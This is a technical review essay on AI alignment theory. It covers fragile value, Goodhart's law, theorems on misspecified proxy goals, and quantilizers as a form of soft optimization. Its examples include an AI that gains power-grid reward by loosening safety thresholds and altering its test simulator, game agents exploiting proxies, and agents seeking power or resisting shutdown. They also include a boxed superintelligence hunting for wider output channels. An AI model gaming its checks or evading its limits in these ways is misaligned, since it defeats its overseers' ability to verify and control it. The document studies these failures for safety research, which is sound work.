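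Customers can't avoid dangers they don't notice. A system might work well up to some level of ability and then fail suddenly, or it might do harm too gradually for anyone to object. Short-term goals may offer little protection if an AI could gain great power within a year or two. Still, an agent can find a new route without taking the most extreme one, so the reply doesn't rule out agents that are both inventive and mild.

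Grace describes what the world might look like if she is right. If small errors in goals are mostly harmless, people told about a system's intentions wouldn't be able to guess whether it was an AI or a human. If systems don't push very hard toward their goals, an AI trying to make Walmart profitable will plan and forecast like a good executive rather than invent nanotechnology to control customers' brains. Yudkowsky also expects much less trouble from weak systems, so good conduct on routine work can't settle the dispute. Good conduct from a very capable agent on a task that required new ideas would be much better evidence for Grace's view.

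### The same argument applied to people

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position. He gives what he considers the closest thing to a formal argument for fragile value. Within a limited set of options, a slightly wrong goal U may be correlated with the true goal V. Extreme optimization searches a far larger set, where the correlation may disappear. Learning that an outcome has the highest possible U would then tell us nothing about its V, so we should expect no more from it than from an outcome picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little to us. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, since it doesn't establish when the correlation disappears.

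Carlsmith then asks why the argument wouldn't apply to other people. Yudkowsky's examples of nearly everything going wrong include a future of one endlessly repeated experience and a future of pleasant illusions inside machines, but some of Carlsmith's friends would approve of such futures. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering, agree on many everyday questions. At the extreme, though, classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians would be content with an empty one. If any small difference in values is fatal, we should distrust everyone else's ideal future, and also the ideals we might have after reading a moving book.

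Carlsmith rejects this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create a future far better than a universe of paperclips, even if their values differ from his. So something must limit the argument for humans, and it might limit it for some AIs as well. One possibility is that people's values would converge if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith regards this as a convenient assumption that nobody has properly defended. Another is that selfish desires saturate, so that people with plenty for themselves and their families start to care more about everyone else. He asks whether designers could make an AI's values saturate too.

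This would make the goal itself somewhat milder, but the flooded workshop suggests that the AI's desire for certainty would also have to saturate.

Carlsmith's picture suggests that two sets of values can look almost identical in ordinary life and diverge only when someone pursues them to the limit. How far they diverge would depend on how they differ and how hard the agent optimizes. Grace's face example suggests instead that a goal learned from enough data would stay close to ours. To decide between these expectations, we need to know which differences between U and V grow as the agent optimizes harder.

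## Does a small error in the goal make maximizing it disastrous?

Several theorems now show which errors in U grow as an agent optimizes harder. Some cover every proxy of a certain kind, but others show only that a bad proxy exists, which is much weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

### Goals that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a designer who can list only part of what matters. The state of the world has L attributes, and V rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound. U depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

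Their first theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute that U omits is at its lower bound there. If one were still above its bound, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources for an attribute that U includes, and score higher, so it would not have settled. Russell remarks that neglected variables "often" go to extremes. In this model they always do, because everything we value uses resources that the agent could use to increase U.

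One of their examples is a service that recommends content. V is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the service starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, so V is 18. If U counts only revenue and engagement, the agent may at first move towards 5, 5, 5 and 5, where V reaches its maximum of 20. But U can still rise, so the agent continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which lowers V to about 14.1.

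That loss is hardly a disaster, but the second theorem gives a condition under which losses are unlimited. The condition is that, for every level v, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and V(s) ≥ v is compact when the lower bounds are ignored. This roughly means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, maximizing any U that omits an attribute eventually brings V down to any given level or below, however low, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, so no weaker condition would give the same guarantee.

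Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that a proxy can also be wrong without omitting anything. Someone who values a weighted sum of two attributes but doesn't know the weights might use the unweighted sum. U might also track something we don't value because that thing usually accompanies something we do value. Neth still considers omissions worth studying, since some valuable things are very hard to measure.

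His main objection is to the compactness condition. Suppose two attributes x and y can't be negative, with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and V = x + y. An agent that maximizes x alone ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, so V ends at about 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if both attributes started at 3, but a rise from 4 if both started at 2. The condition holds in both cases, so we can't use it to determine whether maximizing U will leave us worse off. It also excludes every V that has a worst possible value, even though an agent can still make things worse when there is a limit on how bad they can get.

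Neth proposes a different condition, "Actual Balance". It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If the condition holds, the first theorem implies that maximizing U will eventually leave us worse off than we are now. The start at 3 and 3 satisfies the condition, but the start at 2 and 2 does not.

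This comes close to assuming the conclusion, but only for one attribute, and it is often plausible. If a goal for the whole economy omitted breathable air, no other gain would make up for having none. It is less clear that a goal learned from a lot of data would completely omit anything so important. Neth also stresses that the result concerns the long run and does not show how soon V will start to fall.

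Both papers consider remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent holds the omitted attributes fixed, a suitable U rises only when V does. This form of low impact requires the agent to leave alone things that nobody has listed. They also consider letting people revise U as the world changes. Neth describes "chill optimization", in which people let the agent maximize U until V starts to fall, then stop it and look for a better proxy. People wouldn't need to measure V exactly, but they would have to notice the fall in time, and the agent would have to let them switch it off.

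### Errors with heavy tails

An error may also vary from option to option with no obvious pattern. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write U = V + e, where e is a random error that they assume is independent of V for most of their results. They then keep only the top fraction α of options by U and ask whether U and V are still correlated among those.

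The answer depends mostly on the tails of V and e, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. They become rare extremely fast on a bell curve, which has a light tail. A power law has a heavy tail, so a value ten times as large may be only a hundred times as rare.

Suppose half of all plans are worth 10 points and the other half are worth nothing. U scores 999 plans in 1,000 correctly and overrates the remaining one by between a thousand and a million points, regardless of its true worth. An agent that picks at random from the top 10 percent of plans, as ranked by U, gets one worth 9.95 points on average. If it picks from the top 0.1 percent instead, all its options are overrated and half are worthless, so it averages 5 points, the same as if it had picked at random from all plans.

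As long as e is independent of V, choosing among options that score above some threshold is, on average, no worse than choosing at random, because a higher V always makes a high score more likely. If e depends on V, it can be much worse. If U overrated only worthless plans in the same example, the top 0.1 percent would average zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which e averages zero at every level of V but has its heaviest tail where V is very low. The worst options then get the highest scores, so expected V falls without limit as the agent selects harder.

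A close correlation between U and V is not enough to tell which case applies. Suppose the correlation is 0.99. If V and e both follow bell curves, U remains a useful guide until the agent selects roughly the best option in 50 billion. If e has a heavy tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rule of thumb that selecting more narrowly than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, that threshold is about the top half.

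Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and look at what happens to V itself. In the benign case, expected V still approaches its maximum as the agent selects harder, even though the correlation fades. In the weak case it stays below the maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" for something milder, a negative correlation between U and V among the top options.)

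If V and e both follow bell curves and V varies more than e does, the result is benign. Among options that score above a high threshold t, expected V is approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · t,

where a is the variance of V, b is the variance of e, and c is their covariance, which is negative if e tends to be high where V is low. The proviso about the variances matters. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the coefficient is −0.25, so V falls as the agent selects harder, without a heavy tail anywhere. One would expect a negative covariance when an agent can raise its score by using up something we value, as it does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

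Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example in which e has a heavy tail and tends to be large where V is small. As the threshold rises, expected V falls toward its minimum of zero, and it falls faster if the tail is lighter. Raising the threshold tenfold divides expected V by about 100 for a power law with exponent 3, but by about 1,000 for one with exponent 4. A heavier tail is therefore not always worse, and how the error depends on V can matter as much as the tail.

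*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on this work to argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that U leaves unconstrained. Nobody can check in advance whether the harmful case holds, because measuring the tail of the error would require measuring V. The paper therefore calls for a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin.

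Their argument shows that a heavy tail is possible, but not that it is likely. The sum of many small, independent errors tends towards a bell curve, which has a light tail. A heavy tail is more plausible if a single flaw can add an enormous amount to the score, as when an agent can take control of whatever records its score. Also, if nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can tell how large the safety margin should be.

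### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about V a designer would have to put into U before a very capable agent could safely maximize it.

A consequentialist objective scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. A reward for curing cancer is consequentialist, whereas a reward for imitating a doctor is not, because it scores the actions themselves. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because the designer can reward a cure without knowing how to find one. But they also leave the agent free to use methods that the designer would never have accepted.

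In the model, the designer fixes U before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns everything about the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected U. V can take values between −1 and 1.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. In the first, someone chooses a policy without any information about the environment or V. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. The highest expected V that such a policy can achieve is the "contemporary value", which roughly represents the world before anyone deploys an AI.

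The other kind of ignorant agent understands its environment perfectly but maximizes a goal unrelated to V. Suppose a superintelligent robot maximizes its score from a random neural network that rates its camera images. It might rearrange the world into whatever pattern scores best, and little that we value would likely survive. The best expected V from maximizing an uninformed goal is called the "primordial value". Marklund and colleagues consider situations where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher.

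Catastrophe here means any performance below a threshold T that lies between these two values. This is broader than the everyday meaning because T can be as high as the contemporary value, and then any performance worse than that of an uninformed policy counts.

Their example is an AI that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it made random changes, it would struggle to get any of them accepted, let alone do serious damage. Suppose instead that it is highly competent and its goal rewards few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The AI loosens the thresholds to prevent the shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages become rarer, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

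The main theorem puts a lower limit on the information a designer needs. If the agent's expected V is at least T, then

I(V; U) ≥ (1/a) · D(T ‖ m + σ/2).

The left side is the mutual information between V and U, which measures how many bits of information U contains about V. A designer who describes V in a message of fixed length needs at least that many bits. On the right, m is the primordial value and σ is the standard deviation of V when an agent maximizes the best uninformed goal. The attainability a is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. The function D measures the gap between two probabilities:

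D(x ‖ y) = x · log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) · log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

A simplified case in the paper shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose that each outcome has a 1 percent chance of being safe, and that all outcomes are divided at random into 1,000 groups. The agent can reach the outcomes in only one group and will choose the one U ranks highest, but the designer doesn't know which group it will be. U therefore has to rank a safe outcome first in most of the groups, even though the agent will face only one of them. For the agent to end up safe at least half the time, U needs about 2.3 bits of information per group, or 2,300 bits in total.

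For the grid AI, an outcome is a whole future history of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one such history might take terabytes. Any one history is also very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would need a contingency plan covering millions or billions of histories, which would be far too much to provide.

This estimate depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. If T is 0.5 and m + σ/2 is 0.001, D is only about 4 bits. Even with an attainability of one in a billion, the bound is then 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. For D to reach a terabyte, m + σ/2 would need trillions of zeros after the decimal point. It may be that small if nearly all conceivable histories are worthless noise, but that is an assumption about the world and can't be derived from the theorem.

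The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one history is good would reveal nothing about another that differs by a single keystroke. Real systems, however, generalize from similar cases. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem for outcomes that fall into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same V, and different cells are independent. The bound keeps its form, but a becomes the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in the cell.

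They argue that this may help very little, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the case they work out, either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is. Without that assumption, the bound can collapse. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. There is then a 63 percent chance that the agent can reach at least one of them, and 1/a falls from a million to about 1.6.

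The dispute about fragile value can be stated more precisely here. "The grid works and nobody gets hurt" covers so many histories that a capable agent could nearly always bring one about. If almost all of them are good, the designer needs to convey little information. But if some are terrible and the agent has a reason to prefer those, the designer must divide this cell of histories into smaller ones, which again takes more bits.

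Marklund and colleagues also ask what an agent can achieve with very little information about V if it doesn't maximize. They let the agent choose a distribution P over policies that maximizes

λ · E[U | P] − KL(P ‖ P₀).

P₀ is the uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P is from P₀, and λ sets the strength of optimization. At λ = 0, the agent samples from P₀. As λ grows, the agent shifts probability towards policies with higher expected U.

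They prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, that for any positive number of bits, there is a U containing at most that much information about V, and a λ > 0, for which the agent does better than the contemporary value. This requires only that the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in how good they really are. The proof takes U to be a small multiple η of V plus random noise. When λ is close to zero, V rises with λ at a rate of η times the average variance of V among the policies in P₀. A little optimization therefore helps, even though unlimited optimization of the same U could be catastrophic.

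The gain may be tiny. Suppose P₀ contains two policies, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the designer doesn't know which is which. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the agent's expected V rises from 0.5 to about 0.5025. The theorem guarantees that a useful setting exists for some U, but it doesn't help a designer find that setting or predict the size of the gain. It also doesn't apply directly to a quantilizer, because a KL penalty puts no fixed cap on how much more likely a single policy can become.

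Marklund and colleagues' theory covers goals that the designer fixes in advance. They hope an agent could do better if people kept correcting its goal while it worked, but they leave open when this would avert a catastrophe. They also leave open whether their conclusions apply to the common practice of stopping a system's training early and then deploying it without further learning. Such a system doesn't explicitly maximize anything once in use, though it might behave as if it did.

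### Worlds in which one wrong state is enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an AI's goal could still be catastrophic if researchers could guarantee that it resembled V in some measurable way.

They define an optimizer as a rule that takes a target U, an initial distribution over states of the world and an amount of power k, and returns a new distribution. It must meet these requirements:

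- At k = 0, the distribution stays as it was.
- Expected U never falls as k increases.
- As k grows without limit, the probability that U exceeds any given level below its upper limit approaches 1.
- Expected U approaches its upper limit.

The last two are equivalent if U is bounded. The Boltzmann optimizer, for example, multiplies the initial probability of each state x by e^(k·U(x)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A goal U is catastrophic if, for every optimizer and every initial distribution, expected V approaches its lowest possible value as k grows.

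In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, |X|, and V and U assign each one a value between 0 and 1. The researchers can guarantee that U and V disagree on at most a fraction β of the states. If V varies across states and never reaches 1, a catastrophic U can meet this condition whenever β ≥ 1/|X|. Since 1/|X| is one state's share, the researchers can exclude catastrophic goals only by requiring U to equal V everywhere.

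In the example, two trains approach a railway junction where an AI controls two switches. Each train can go straight (a) or turn (b). Unnecessary turns cause delays, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting | V (human value) | U (the AI's goal) |
|---|---|---|
| aa: both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ab: only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| ba: only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| bb: both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

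U is right about three of the four states, but the AI will choose the crash, the one state U gets wrong. For a Boltzmann optimizer that starts with equal probabilities, expected V falls from 0.50 at k = 0 to 0.49 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 10 and 0.006 at k = 50. With 20 switches there would be about a million settings, and an error in U about one of them could be enough to cause the same failure.

The test can be less strict if people would be completely happy with any of several states. If V takes at least three different values and n states are perfect, a catastrophic U can pass only if β ≥ (n + 1)/|X|. Such a U has to underrate every perfect state as well as overrate the worst one, because otherwise the AI might choose a perfect state.

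In the continuous version, a state is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and V and U are continuous functions that range from 0 to 1. The researchers guarantee that, at a randomly drawn state, U and V differ by more than α with a probability below β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every V and any positive α and β, however small, some U meets this guarantee and is catastrophic. They construct U by copying V, lowering it slightly at V's best states, which the tolerance α allows, and adding a very thin spike at V's worst state, so that U is highest there.

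A rule against very steep changes in U would exclude the thinnest spikes but may not help much in a world with many dimensions. A region that spans a tenth of the range in each of 100 dimensions fills only one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the whole space, so random testing would almost certainly miss it.

Cross and colleagues also respond to Neth's point that a proxy can go wrong even if it omits nothing, by considering goals that include everything people value but weigh it differently. An AI that runs a restaurant might value both the number of meals and the satisfaction of its customers, yet choose the cheapest possible ingredients to serve more meals. A state is efficient if improving any attribute would reduce another. If the set of possible states is bounded, a goal of this kind can push V down to a given level exactly when some efficient state has a V that low. The AI ends up at an efficient state,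 so the outcome is no worse than the worst way to divide the resources without waste.

A slight misweighting can be enough to make maximizing the goal disastrous. In their earlier paper on means and ends, Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that gets a large reward M for reaching its real goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If each round takes 1,000 steps, the agent gets an average reward of M/1,000 per step. Suppose that U also gives M/20 per step for staying at a stage that is useful only as a route to the goal. The agent can now get 50 times as much reward by staying there, so it never reaches the goal.

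The fragility paper proves that catastrophic goals exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. It calls the goal with the spike unnatural, and predicts that the most natural goals that pass a strong test would agree well with human values. To estimate the danger, one would need to know how likely training is to produce each goal. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that training favors simple functions, but the probability of a particular goal would then depend on the language used to measure simplicity.

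### "Tends to", "can" and the case for a limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem gives the strongest support for "tends to", because it covers every U that omits an attribute. It supports Yudkowsky's claim about extremes more firmly than his claim about disaster. Under Neth's condition, the agent also leaves us worse off than we are today, but the loss can be small if the omitted attributes have little room to fall. For goals like these, slower optimization would only delay the harm. The agent needs a reason to stop, or a limit on what it may do to things that U doesn't mention.

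Marklund and colleagues come closest to showing that disaster is the usual result, since their bound applies to every U that contains too little information about V. Anyone who thinks good outcomes are extremely rare and hard to generalize about should accept that maximizing a slightly wrong goal tends to be disastrous, and should refuse to let a very capable agent maximize a fixed goal. Someone who shares Grace's view that systems learn human values well from data can reject those assumptions, and the theorem then provides little evidence about how dangerous maximizing would be.

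The work on tails supports the claim that a small error in the goal tends to make maximizing it disastrous, but only where the error has a harmful tail or depends on V in a harmful way. Nobody has shown that either condition holds for human values in general. Cross and colleagues establish only that a small error can make maximizing the goal disastrous. Even so, this means a designer can't certify a goal as safe to maximize by testing its average accuracy. The designer needs either a guarantee that covers every state or an agent that can't put most of its probability on a state that U overrates.

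A quantilizer is an agent of the second kind if the state is rare under γ. If human signallers at the junction cause a crash once in a million decisions, a 10 percent quantilizer that copies them causes one at most once in 100,000 decisions, even with the faulty U from the table.

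## Is there a set of actions both safe and useful enough to sample from?

Railway signalling is an easy case for a quantilizer, because professionals who route trains usually do it well and rarely cause a crash. For harder tasks, Taylor and colleagues call the choice of γ the main problem with the design. A random action from γ has to be safe, and a random action from the top 1 percent of γ has to be likely to succeed.

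Let s be the probability under γ of a plan that works, and d the probability of a disastrous one. To find a working plan most of the time, the agent needs a q that isn't much larger than s. With q = s, any action can become 1/s times as likely as it was under γ, so the chance of a disaster can be as high as d/s. The table shows this upper bound when d is one in a trillion.

| Chance that a plan drawn from γ works | q | Highest possible chance of disaster |
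|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻² | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 10⁻¹² | 1 |

If people would come up with a working plan only once in a billion attempts, the bound on the quantilizer's expected hidden harm is a billion times the average for a random action from γ. If that average is one cent, the bound is $10 million.

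Working plans can therefore be rare under γ, as long as disasters are far rarer. That is plausible for jobs people do every day, but for a task nobody has done, both probabilities are tiny and we don't know which is smaller.

Past experience can't show that a quantilizer is safe when q is very small. If people have made a million decisions without a disaster, a standard statistical rule puts the disaster rate below about three in a million, with 95 percent confidence. A 1 percent quantilizer would then cause a disaster in at most about three of every 10,000 decisions. With a q of one in a million, the same record would put no limit on the quantilizer's disaster rate.

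### Where γ could come from

The simplest γ gives every action the same probability. Suppose a humanoid robot has to make coffee. Nearly all random sequences of motor commands would leave it twitching on the floor, which is fairly safe but makes no coffee, so q would have to be extremely small. Suppose instead that γ comes from people who steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time. A quantilizer that copies the best 25 percent of their attempts should nearly always make coffee, and anything dangerous that people might do becomes at most four times as likely.

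A uniform γ can also favor agents that gain or keep power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. The character can go left and die at once, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Death gets the highest utility in only two of the six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, so a maximizer survives in the other four.

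Turner and Tadepalli's theorem concerns a set of outcomes B that contains n copies of a smaller set A, just as the two fruit outcomes contain two copies of the single death outcome. If we shuffle any utility function's values among the outcomes in every possible way, the shuffles that make the agent more likely to choose from B than from A outnumber those that do the opposite by at least n to one. This holds for maximizers, satisficers, quantilizers and even utility minimizers. Turner and Tadepalli count staying alive as a form of power, because a live agent can still reach many outcomes.

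The result for quantilizers, however, assumes that γ is uniform over the available options. In Pac-Man, such a γ gives survival a probability of two-thirds before the agent has ranked anything. With another γ, the tendency to seek power can disappear. Suppose an office AI that has finished its work can either shut down or stay on, and there are two ways to stay on. If γ gives shutting down a probability of 98 percent and each way of staying on 1 percent, a 10 percent quantilizer stays on at most 20 percent of the time, whatever utilities its designers assign. The theorem also counts shuffled utility functions regardless of which ones designers would choose. It is a good reason not to build γ by counting possible plans, but it doesn't show that a quantilizer based on human behavior would seek power.

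Human behavior also has problems as a set to sample from. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests training a model to generate the kinds of actions people take, then asking it what a good person would do in a particular job. The model might imitate someone who merely thinks of themselves as good. Designers could ask for an unusually capable person, but a more capable biologist is also more likely to invent something with terrible side effects. With a language model, such requests can weaken the protection even before the agent ranks anything because, as Carey points out, a prompt people would rarely write amounts to a very low q.

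Lowering q further favors samples that are improbable under the model. These might include the work of a biologist on the best day of their life, but also an imitation of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful. A reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that don't imitate anyone, and worried more that the human data might be unsafe to begin with.

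A very accurate model of one person might also leave the agent with almost nothing to choose from. Suppose the model assigns a 99.9 percent probability to the person doing X. Even if every alternative scores higher than X, a 1 percent quantilizer will choose an alternative only 10 percent of the time. Designers could widen γ by including many people, or by varying the ideas one person starts from, since people often miss a good course of action because it didn't occur to them. But a wider γ includes more behavior that the designers have never seen and so have less reason to trust.

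### A few bits of choice

A November 2021 LessWrong post calls quantilizers a failure for a different reason, arguing that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. That limit is about 6.6 bits when q is 1 percent and about 30 bits when q is one in a billion.

To see why such an optimizer can match a quantilizer, suppose a fixed program generates a long list of strategies that look like random draws from γ. About one in 100 is in the top 1 percent, so the first few hundred very probably include at least one. The optimizer can specify that strategy's position in the list with 6.6 bits plus a small constant.

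The argument in the other direction assumes that a strategy someone can describe in n bits has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ under γ, which would be true if γ came from running random computer programs. The best strategy of six or seven bits would then have a probability of around 1 percent, and a quantilizer with a somewhat smaller q would do at least as well as that strategy.

The post objects that people at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and had generally found this unsatisfactory. If a quantilizer is just another AI with restricted output, it should be unsatisfactory too.

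This doesn't follow, because the danger of a few bits depends on what they select. If γ consists of human attempts to make coffee, a 25 percent quantilizer resembles a superintelligence that can send only two bits, to choose which of four human attempts the robot copies. If the four attempts are a fresh random sample from γ, the superintelligence can't make any attempt more than four times as likely as it was, however cleverly it chooses. This is the same as the quantilizer's own limit of 1/q. The limit would fail if the superintelligence could choose from the same list every time, because it could then keep picking one rare and harmful entry. The post compares only how well the two agents score on U, which doesn't capture this difference.

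The two designs may also differ internally. A superintelligence behind a narrow channel might look for a wider one, for example by exploiting faults in its own hardware. An agent that samples and ranks human actions need not contain anything that would search for one.

The argument is stronger as an objection about usefulness. An agent that chooses among 100 finished plans can't add skill that none of them contains, so γ must already supply nearly all the ability. Jermyn adds that gaining bits of optimization this way takes a lot of computing power. A thousand draws from γ give the agent about 10 bits, and a million give it only 20. Developers might gain more by using the same computing power for a larger model.

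### What U might leave out

Even if designers have a good γ, whether they should quantilize depends on what they assume about the hidden part of the goal. Carey studies this with a "robust reward problem", which consists of:

- a set of actions;
- an explicit reward U, which the agent knows;
- a set of possible implicit rewards I, one of which is the real one;
- a distribution of human demonstrations, which serves as γ.

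The true value of an action is V = U + I, where U is the explicit reward and I is the implicit reward. The demonstrations are "k-adequate" if E_γ[I] ≥ −k, meaning that people lose at most k on average through things the explicit reward leaves out. Teachers can therefore leave something out of the explicit reward, as long as they get it roughly right in their own behavior. The agent's objective is to find the strategy with the highest guaranteed V, whichever implicit reward is the real one.

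In the table, an imitator is an agent that samples from γ without ranking anything, and c is a number that isn't negative.

| Limit on the implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed V |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizer | E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c | Maximizer or imitator, whichever guarantees more | max U − c, or E_γ[U] − k |
| No limit | Imitator | E_γ[U] − k |

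Taylor's theorem assumes that I is never positive, so actions have no hidden benefits. If hidden benefits are possible, they can conceal serious harm in the average. Suppose that k = 1, c = 5 and q = 0.1. If 90 percent of human actions have a hidden benefit of 5 and the other 10 percent do 55 units of hidden harm, people lose only 1 unit on average. A quantilizer whose ranking happens to pick out the harmful 10 percent loses 55. Without hidden benefits, the same average loss would limit the quantilizer's loss to 10.

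Suppose hidden harm can't exceed c but hidden benefits have no limit. In the worst case, every action the quantilizer keeps does harm c, and large benefits among the actions it drops make the demonstrations look acceptable. The quantilizer then gets E_Q[U] − c. A maximizer guarantees max U − c, which is at least as good. If the best action scores 20, human actions average 8, k = 1 and c = 10, maximizing guarantees 10 and imitation guarantees 7. If c is 15, maximizing guarantees only 5, so imitation is better.

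If I is unbounded in both directions, only exact imitation is safe. Any other strategy makes at least one action more likely than it was under γ and at least one less likely. The more likely action could cause arbitrarily large harm that went unnoticed in the demonstrations because an equally large benefit from the less likely action offset it.

An AI that acts freely in the world probably belongs in this unlimited case, because its actions have distant effects. Taylor's assumption is more believable for a narrow task, as long as the AI doesn't displace ordinary actions that occasionally do a great deal of good.

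Even under Taylor's assumption, imitation may offer the better guarantee. Reducing q from 1 (imitation) to 0.5 raises the largest possible hidden loss from k to 2k. This improves the guarantee only if the average score of the top half of human actions exceeds the average for all human actions by more than k, and the agent gains little from being selective when the scores barely differ.

### Three games

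Carey also tested quantilizers in three games, each with a proxy that an agent could exploit.

| Game | What the designer wants | Proxy | What the maximizer did | Human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Drive out of a valley to the finish quickly | How far right the car is at each step | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 |
| Hopper | Keep a simulated robot upright and moving forward | Average forward lean at the ankle | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
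| Video Pinball | Score highly without trapping the ball | Score in the game | Kept the ball bouncing between two bumpers | 380 |

For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by the proxy and trained a neural network to copy those in the top fraction. The reported fractions range from one half to one in 100. The imitator learned from all the recordings, and the maximizer used reinforcement learning to raise the proxy.

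All three maximizers got high proxy scores and performed badly by the true measure. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in every game, though the theory did not guarantee this for any of them.

The comparison with imitation is much less favorable, although the paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but quantilizers with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

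This is nearly the opposite of what the theory suggests. Video Pinball is the only one of the three games in which the implicit reward has an upper limit, since trapping the ball can only lower the true score. But lowering q produced no clear trend in the game score there, so the quantilizers apparently weren't getting much better even at the proxy. The theorem describes an ideal quantilizer, but Carey had a limited set of recordings (the top 10 percent for pinball is only 38 games) and a network that copied them imperfectly.

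Hopper shows how a quantilizer can succeed without a guarantee. Among human players, forward lean correlated with good performance, so the recordings with the highest proxy scores were also better by the true measure. The proxy became misleading when the maximizer leaned further than was useful. A designer who can measure V on past attempts could therefore check whether U predicts V in those attempts before deciding to quantilize. This check wouldn't show what happens in the rarest part of γ, but it could show that ranking by U is useless and that imitation would be safer.

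### How small to make q

Suppose that 90 percent of γ consists of ordinary plans with U = 1 and 9.9 percent consists of skilled plans with U = 10. Neither kind has hidden costs. The remaining 0.1 percent consists of exploits with U = 100 and a hidden cost of 200.

| q | Expected U | Expected V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.01 | 19 | −1 |
| 0.001 | 100 | −100 |

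Most of the plans the agent keeps at q = 0.5 are still mediocre, and at q = 0.001 they are all exploits. The best of these values is 0.1, but the designer can see only the column for U. If every high score came from an exploit, no value of q would give a good result, and the designer would need a better U.

A variant of the quantilizer keeps every action that scores within, say, 10 percent of the best score, instead of a fixed share of γ. It is less likely to choose a mediocre plan but more likely to keep only exploits, as it would in the example.

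The variant is more promising if the score has a ceiling and designers make sure some safe plan can nearly reach it. For example, they could ask for one paperclip, give no credit for a second, and supply the AI with steel, simple machinery and robot arms. If one safe plan scores close to the maximum, many similar plans probably do too, so the agent has a good chance of picking one. The designers rely on their own judgment that a safe plan exists, which is reasonable for a paperclip they could make themselves but much less so for a cure nobody has found.

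Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes to derive q from how well the agent knows V:

1. The agent learns a model φ. For each policy π, φ gives a probability distribution over how good π really is, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Designers test φ on new examples drawn from γ. From the results, they calculate a generalization bound B, which is an upper limit on the model's average error: E_γ[−log φ(V(π) | π)] ≤ B.
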